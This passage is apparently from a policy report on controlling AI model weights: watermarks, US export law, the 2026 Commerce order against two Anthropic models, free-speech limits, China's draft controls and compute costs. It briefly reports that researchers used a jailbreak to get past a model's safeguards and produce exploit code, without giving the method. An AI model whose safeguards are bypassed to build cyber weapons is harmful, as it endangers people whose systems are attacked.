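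Marks are more useful for a limited release. If each customer receives a slightly different version, a leaked copy can be traced to the customer it came from, as long as the mark survives and customers don't compare their copies to find it. Mistral's chief executive said that its leaked model carried a watermark. A watermark can help a company confirm a leak and may deter another, but Mistral's didn't reverse the leak. In a public release everyone gets the same file, so a mark can't show which recipient a copy came from.

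Hosting sites keep the closest thing to a public record of copies. Hugging Face records who uploaded a model and when, shows how often users download it, and lets uploaders name the model they built theirs from. Developers can also require people to identify themselves before downloading. These records show which models are popular and what people have openly built on them, but they are a poor measure of how many copies exist. One company's automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while one person may download it once and pass it to thousands of others. Uploaders also aren't forced to name the parent model truthfully.

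It would therefore be feasible to keep a registry of released models, at least those shared openly, with each one's developer, hash, fingerprint and known descendants, but not a registry of their copies. Removing a model from a site stops new downloads there, and the site's records may identify some earlier ones, but they can't show where the downloaded copies went next.

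## Whether United States export law can reach published weights

Nobody can count or recall the copies of a published model, so a government that wants to control the weights must act before or when the developer uploads them. In the United States, export law is the most likely tool because it already covers files and know-how as well as goods. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main rules for civilian items that also have military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

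### What the regulations count as an export

The EAR apply to "items", which can be commodities, software or technology. An etching machine in a chip factory is a commodity, for example, and the program that runs it is software. Technology is the information needed to develop, produce or use such things. BIS puts the more sensitive items on a control list, where each entry has a code and its own licence rules. An exporter can usually send anything else without a licence, unless the rules restrict the destination, the recipient or the intended use.

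Sending an item out of the country is an export, whether it goes by ship or by email. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can hardly read, or releases to permanent residents of the United States, who don't count as foreign persons.

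Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) takes published material out of the regulations. Technology or software is published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and the section lists posting on an open website as one way to publish. Once anyone may download a model's weights, an American company can send a copy to a laboratory in Beijing without an EAR licence for the file.

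The exclusion for published material does not cover a partial release. When Meta shared its language model with approved researchers in 2023, the public could not get the weights, so they would not have qualified. Models that anyone can download under a licence forbidding certain uses, as many developers allow, are harder to classify. Since the rule is concerned with restrictions on further dissemination, a ban on military use probably leaves the weights published, but a ban on sharing them would not.

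The exclusion suits papers, books and lectures better than it suits weights, which are a finished product, but the regulations treat them all alike.

### The short life of control number 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the control list for the first time. The entry, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The "E" in the code stands for technology, so BIS was treating weights as technical information rather than software. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights almost anywhere abroad, with exceptions for companies based in close allies.

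BIS expressly excluded published weights from its controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion because it left most open-source development uncontrolled. Section 734.7 would probably have excluded published weights anyway, but BIS also had a policy reason: it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exclusion made little practical difference in early 2025 because Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, or 38% of the threshold.

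The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. This was sensible, since guarding such a model does little for security. But every stronger open release would have raised the threshold for the controls, including releases by foreign companies over which BIS had no authority.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about the remote use of chips. BIS never enforced the earlier rule, so the control list has never had an enforced entry for model weights.

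### Could the government license the first upload?

Weights are still private when a developer starts to upload them. On a strict reading of the regulations, the developer is sending an unpublished item to people abroad, and Commerce could require a licence for the upload, but not for the copies that follow. On a looser reading, the upload counts as publishing, so the exclusion for published material already covers it.

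BIS's past guidance supports the looser reading. For years the regulations included a supplement of questions and answers, one of which concerned a researcher who wanted to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. BIS explained that the researcher needed no licence because the regulations did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. A developer could make the same argument for uploading weights.

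Commerce could change the text, though, and section 734.7 already contains two exceptions it could copy. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations until its publisher tells the government where to find it. Since 2020, files ready for making a gun on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool have also stayed under the regulations after someone posts them online. A third exception, for weights above some threshold of compute or ability, might take only a few lines.

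An export rule against publishing weights would bind American developers, who are easy to find and have a lot to lose. It would do almost nothing about later copies, even if its wording covered them, because officials would have to find and prosecute people for sharing a file that thousands of others already had.

A licence to publish weights would also differ from an ordinary export licence, for which the exporter normally names a recipient and a use, and officials judge whether both are acceptable. A public upload has no specific recipient, so officials would be deciding whether everyone in the world may have the model, including hostile armies. They would have to refuse any model they would not knowingly let a company sell to China. A developer could instead offer the weights only to customers it had checked, but an essay in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core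 of open access, do little about misuse within the United States and probably stifle American innovation.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The government made a much broader claim in June 2026, about two models with unpublished weights. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He told the company it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

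Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had earlier used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but had not used it against an AI model. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a commentary by former State Department legal adviser Egan (2026), treats the controls as unprecedented.

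The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The law firm Spencer Fane, which later represented one of Anthropic's customers, reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the result a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes how serious the jailbreak was.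 The company said that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

If Anthropic was right, the order denied one company's customers a capability that anyone could get elsewhere. Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised this point on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight models that remained unrestricted, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard.

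Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

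The order took effect within hours because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. If the company had published them at launch, the same order could have shut down Anthropic's own service but would not have affected the copies on other people's machines.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A customer of a hosted model receives answers but doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

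The essay expects the Commerce Department to raise distillation as an objection. If a foreign laboratory can recover much of Fable 5's ability by training its own model on Fable 5's answers, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the model. The essay replies that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. This reply is convincing for foreign users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. The better argument for users abroad is that Anthropic sends them answers and keeps the model.

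Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a different theory, in which the model's answers are the export. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer that explained how to build one might count as technology. This would give Commerce a reason to control some answers, but most of a model's answers have nothing to do with controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

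Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the regulations had not traditionally covered such use. The bill is reasonable evidence for that view, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

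The two legal provisions Lutnick chose also caused problems. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the statute requires for such controls.

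The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published material, since the public could already use Fable 5. This looks like a poor defence, because section 734.7 depends on whether people can get the technology or software itself, and the public could only buy answers from the model.

A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published on 31 July, quotes one of the firm's lawyers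 complaining that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The dismissal left the legal question open, and the next challenger will face the same difficulties. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies' actions. A company therefore has to show that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, and its case may become moot if Commerce withdraws the order before the court rules. Most companies in Anthropic's position would probably rather negotiate than sue.

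### Why unpublished weights are the easier case

Much of this difficulty disappears when the weights themselves cross the border. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A developer that emails its weights to a company abroad has exported them in the ordinary sense. Giving them to a foreign engineer in California is probably a deemed export. The Harvard essay accepts this point, though it doubts almost everything else about the June order.

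A control on unpublished weights would therefore have a firm legal basis, but it would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees, because ordinary customers never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and in time make it hard for American laboratories to hire from abroad.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Under the current regulations, Commerce can restrict transfers of unpublished weights, which would include early copies that a developer gives to foreign partners before a public release. With a change to section 734.7, it could also require a licence for the release itself. Once weights are published, the regulations no longer cover them, so Commerce has to control what is still scarce, chiefly the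 chips and data centres that people need to run or improve a large model.

### Would a licence to publish violate free speech?

A rule requiring developers to get official permission before publishing weights would soon be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens. The best-known challenges to such export rules concern encryption code.

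Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method along with its source code, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The judges held that source code can be speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no effective supervision by the courts. But they kept the ruling narrow and stressed that they were not treating all software as expressive. The full court then withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

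Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department decided that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a licence, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It also accepted that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, which gives the government more room to regulate code than to regulate a pamphlet. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid, because they had just changed.

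Weights are harder to defend on this reasoning, since nobody reads them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare instead describes language models as models of expressive activity, with a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which courts allow to be restricted only for the most compelling reasons. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It denies that a chatbot's answers are communications between people but accepts that some laws on AI systems or weights could be unconstitutional.

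Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger under the existing rulings, because the appeals courts in the Bernstein and Junger cases both relied on the fact that programmers read source code. The government would have to be careful with the argument, however, because if weights are just instructions for a machine, they resemble object code, and showing them to a foreign engineer in California would no longer be a deemed export. Treating weights as technical information, as BIS did in 4E091, keeps them under the deemed-export rule but makes them look more like something the First Amendment protects.

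Files for printed guns may be a closer comparison than encryption code, because they, like weights, are mainly used to make a machine do something. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol. The State Department ordered the group to take them down while officials decided whether the files needed an export licence, but by then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Defense Distributed sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the rules while the case went on. The majority reasoned that any files the group posted in the meantime would stay online for good even if it lost, whereas a delay would harm the group only temporarily. It didn't decide whether the files were speech.

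That reasoning would help the government in a case about weights. Because a published model cannot be recalled, export law is nearly useless after the release, but a judge also has a reason to keep a release on hold until the case is over. This doesn't settle who should win in the end, and the courts in Defense Distributed never reached a final answer either. The State Department settled in 2018, several states sued to block the settlement, and the government moved the files to the Commerce Department's regulations in 2020, with the special exception described above.

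Congress has also limited the use of emergency powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency, but its Berman Amendment forbids using the act to block trade in "informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 federal judges relied on this clause to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials too. Finished weights might fit that description better than answers, because the Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists, and a model generates its answers on request. The Export Control Reform Act has no such clause, so the Berman Amendment makes emergency powers a poor substitute for the EAR but doesn't protect anyone from the EAR.

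In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. Based on the Bernstein ruling, these could be published criteria, a short deadline for officials and a quick appeal to a judge. The order of 12 June had none of them. It would be unwise to base a licence for publishing weights on that order, because a developer could challenge the licensing procedure without having to prove that weights are speech.

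### Secret from the moment of creation

Nuclear weapon information is under much stricter law. The "born secret" doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and on the production of fissile material, no matter who creates the data or what sources they use. This "Restricted Data" stays restricted until the government declassifies it, even if somebody publishes it. Under the EAR, by contrast, information usually starts out free of special controls, and publishing it removes any that it has acquired.

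The government tested the Act's power over the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapon plants. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish it. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would suspend its rights for a time, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

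The order lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on whether the Act can constitutionally restrict what private citizens work out for themselves.

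Congress could write a similar law for weights, restricting any model above some threshold as soon as its training ends. Such a law would remove the dispute about the first upload, because publishing would no longer lift the control. Defining what the law covers would be harder than it is for nuclear information, because Restricted Data concerns a single subject with few civilian uses outside the power industry, while the same weights let a general-purpose model write poetry and attack a network. The law would have to restrict the whole model or rely on tests that can separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

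A restriction on publishing weights would also be vulnerable to disclosure by someone else, which is what ended the *Progressive* case. Disclosure would be easier with weights, because a leaker would only have to copy a file, whereas Hansen had to work out the design again.

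## What governments can do about weights released abroad

Even a "born secret" law for weights would bind only developers that American courts can reach. The strongest released weights come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government decides whether they become public. Once they are public, other governments can regulate only what people and companies in their own jurisdiction do with them.

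### Beijing's talks with the laboratories

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, three leading AI developers, about curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the American security think tank CNAS. The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) adds that officials might make stealing or leaking Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

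The ministry also asked whether and how the companies could stop foreigners from downloading weights, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026). That would be hard for any model still public in China, because a single user there could repost the weights abroad. To keep weights in the country, a developer would have to hold them on its own servers or give them only to users it had checked.

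The talks settled nothing at the time. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. The only written proposal was an unofficial one from a round table of legal scholars. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's analysts suspect that support for open weights is less durable than those leaders believe.

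On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the next day President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and then to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Some observers took the first phrase as a final decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Chinese officials insist on both openness and security and have not yet decided how to balance them. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

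Webster points out that the Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and infers that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. That may be right, but the inference assumes officials knew what each model could do before its release.

China has practical reasons to allow these releases. According to an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, China can't accumulate hardware as the United States does, so it releases models and lets developers around the world improve them. This offsets some of the effect of American chip controls. Webster adds that open releases help start-ups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on American companies' high prices.

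Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, because anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets seem more likely to change it. Evidence is mixed on how close Chinese models are to the frontier in cyber ability. RANE says GLM 5.2 is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, while an American and British government analysis that Webster cites rated top Chinese models well behind the frontier in offensive cyber ability. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so both assessments could be correct.

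### What the October draft covers

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and Science Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The official text is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* had noted during the July talks that any new measures could go into this catalogue.

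China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two more bans, on the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and on AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need a licence. Exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights) would also need one, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Kimi K3 is above that threshold, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

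The draft places light controls on public release. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson explained that publishing a restricted technology counts as an export but qualifies for an automatic licence, which in most cases would let the company go ahead as soon as it files. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls, much as it does under the EAR. The weights of Kimi K3 are therefore exempt, but the company would have to file to release a successor of the same size.

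| How a restricted Chinese model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As weights published for anyone | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

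Under these rules, a company could publish a model to the whole world more easily than it could install the same model for one foreign bank. If the ordinary licence were slow to get, the company might publish the weights to avoid needing it. The ministry says the easier rules for publication are meant to support open source, so it may accept this outcome.

Washington's June order against Anthropic cut off foreign users of a hosted model, while published weights stayed uncontrolled. The Chinese draft would do almost the reverse, controlling where weights go and leaving hosted use alone. In July, FDD's *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from another American think tank, had likened the idea of Chinese controls to the June order.

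Even automatic licences would give the ministry two things it lacked, notice of each large release and the ability to require real approval later by withdrawing the automatic treatment. The outright bans could matter more than the licences if officials apply them to general-purpose models that may write malicious code, and not only to tools built for attacks.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of what a model can do. For a dense model, in which every weight takes part in every step, training takes roughly

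C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^26 operations. One with 2.1 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^26, yet only this larger, less heavily trained model would cross the Chinese line. A developer that wanted to avoid the filing could stay just below 2 trillion and train for longer.

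The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. An interim rule has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The registration form has fields for the recipient and the destination country, which suit a sale better than a public release.

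Releases continued under the interim rule. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). By the same day, the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could be downloaded, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In the commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open models, but evidence from that first week suggests that officials were more interested in knowing about releases than in stopping them.

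### What importing countries can do

An essay in Just Security lists measures that American officials have floated against Chinese models: a ban on government use, a national emergency declaration, disclosure requirements, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and hostile hearings in Congress. It also mentions export controls, which are poorly suited to files that come from abroad, and calls this the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

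A ban on government purchase or use binds public agencies and, if the government chooses, its contractors. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025. Australia went further a few days later and ordered federal agencies to find and remove DeepSeek products from their systems. Such an order can delete copies only from machines the government controls. Both governments worried mainly about an app that sends users' data to China. An agency that runs the published weights on its own servers avoids that problem, although the model could still contain hidden flaws or political bias.

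Governments could hold companies liable for storing foreign models or running them for customers. Congress has already used this method against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A 2024 law threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of up to $5,000 for each American user, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. TikTok briefly shut down in the United States because it couldn't operate without those companies. That law covers apps with more than a million monthly users, so Congress would need a new one to make Hugging Face and American cloud companies delete Chinese models. Deleting them would hurt users who don't have the hardware to run a large model themselves. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights would keep them, and Chinese sites would continue to offer them.

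Lawmakers could also penalize people who download the weights. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Officials would have trouble enforcing such a ban against private users, since outsiders can detect little when someone runs a model at home.

The Commerce Department can already block transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky's program then removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's product. Kaspersky could do this because antivirus software regularly contacts its maker for updates. A file of weights has no such connection, so even a cooperative Chinese developer couldn't delete it from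 a user's computer.

BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. It restricts the exporters who supply them, but it doesn't forbid anyone to download what a listed company gives away. BIS added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, and Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing can make a company's next model harder to train by cutting off its supplies, but it doesn't affect models already released.

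Financial sanctions go further, because they forbid Americans to deal with the target at all. Treasury sanctions on a Chinese laboratory would stop Americans from investing in it or paying for its online service. Free downloads are harder to block, partly because of the exemption for informational materials described earlier. The courts have also limited sanctions on software that nobody controls. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the service's unchangeable programs were not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. No one can withdraw published weights either, but their developer may still claim copyright and enforce a licence, so a court could treat them differently.

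None of these measures directly governs users in third countries. An essay in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telecom equipment that Chinese companies once sold in countries such as Ethiopia. Both provide an indispensable technology at little or no cost and make it easier for the supplier to sell the rest of the system. Dependence on weights is milder in one respect, because China can't take back a model that another government has already downloaded. That government could keep using it, but wouldn't get newer versions if Beijing stopped releasing them.

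### The industry letter of 24 July

American companies already use Chinese open models widely, so broad restrictions would also do harm at home. On 24 July more than 200 companies and organisations, though not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models let businesses adapt AI to their needs without depending on one supplier, and that competition keeps prices down. They asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared data and testing tools.

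The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This is a good reason to give defenders access, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs the weights, because a company could give vetted defenders a closed model. The signatories' better reply is that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

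Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software to people who run open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models but also release some open ones, signed as well. The letter does not mention China. It argues for an American open ecosystem, so it does not rule out a narrower restriction on foreign models.

Amodei's statement three days later also opposed a ban, but its call for mandatory safety tests is in tension with the letter's warning against "premature restrictions". The two also differed in emphasis on distillation, which the signatories defended as a normal technique while accepting action against unlawful uses. The Just Security essay also favours regulating Chinese models over banning them.

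### Nuclear suppliers and model suppliers

Nuclear exporters faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when no government could stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants by controlling only its own companies. Seven countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules, and their talks became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The seven included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals but both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

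A supplier outside the group could still undercut its rules. China did not join until 2004, and in the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. After joining, China built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement exempted them. The October draft has a similar gap, since it exempts everything Chinese developers have already published.

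A nuclear supplier can cancel a sale partway through. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, then pulled out in 1978 under American pressure, before the plant was complete. Publishing model weights leaves no comparable period in which diplomacy could stop the transfer. A foreign nuclear supplier also has to build or ship something for each customer, while a developer that publishes weights supplies everyone at once.

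An agreement between two governments could help delay the release of dangerous models even if neither government was perfectly reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and that each has a 95% chance of holding back for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If two governments decide for all ten, and each government has the same 95% chance of holding back, the chance is 0.95^2, or about 90%.

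In September 2026 the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Both governments also worry about AI that can carry out cyberattacks, which was the stated reason for the June order and one of the reasons for the October draft. A joint rule on testing for that ability before release would be the closest equivalent to the London guidelines. The rule would not cover developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, unless their governments joined.

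China would give up more than the United States under such a rule, because its companies publish the strongest open models and use them to offset American chip controls. It would probably ask the United States to ease those controls in return.

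## How much computing power released weights still need

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the chips that run them are the main thing governments can still keep scarce. How much protection this gives depends on how someone uses the weights. Running one copy takes few chips, serving a large population takes many, and training the model into a much better one can take a large cluster for weeks or months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is among the largest models that anyone can download.

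### Running one copy

A model runs at full speed only if its weights fit in the chips' fast memory. The weights take up

M = P × b

where P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bytes that each one takes. At 4 bits, or half a byte, for each parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips has 640 gigabytes, enough for the model and some of the working memory that each conversation needs.

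K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits each, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on how Moonshot trained the model. The published files are only about 1.4 terabytes, or four bits per parameter, so they already include most of the saving possible from using fewer bits per parameter. They would barely fit on eighteen 80-gigabyte chips, which in practice means three servers.

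In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, the technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) reports official advice to run K3 on at least 64 chips. These would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw almost 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can provide. The advice is probably meant for companies with many users, since the model fits on fewer than a third as many chips. Someone who wants K3 for a single project can rent the hardware instead. Three servers would cost $72 an hour, assuming a price of $3 an hour for each chip.

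K3 can even run without AI chips, though slowly. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many smaller parts, only a few of which process each token. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, with 104 billion active parameters. The other experts must stay in memory because the next token may need them, but the computer reads only about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. A business server with enough ordinary memory, moving 500 gigabytes a second, could write nearly 10 tokens a second at best. At that speed, a million tokens would take about 29 hours, which is too slow for a public service but acceptable for a patient user with one task.

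### Running thousands

Computation becomes the limit when many people use a model at once. For each token, every active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters. Training takes the 6N per token of the earlier formula, because working out how to adjust each weight is about twice as much work again. If a developer trains on D tokens, the same number of operations could later process

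6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens. Both rules leave out some work, such as the extra computation that long documents require, but they give the right scale.

Moonshot has not published the number of tokens it used to train K3. *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on the previous model, says that K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Training K2 therefore took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. The same number of operations could generate 46.5 trillion tokens, enough for about 29,500 simultaneous conversations running nonstop for a year at 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

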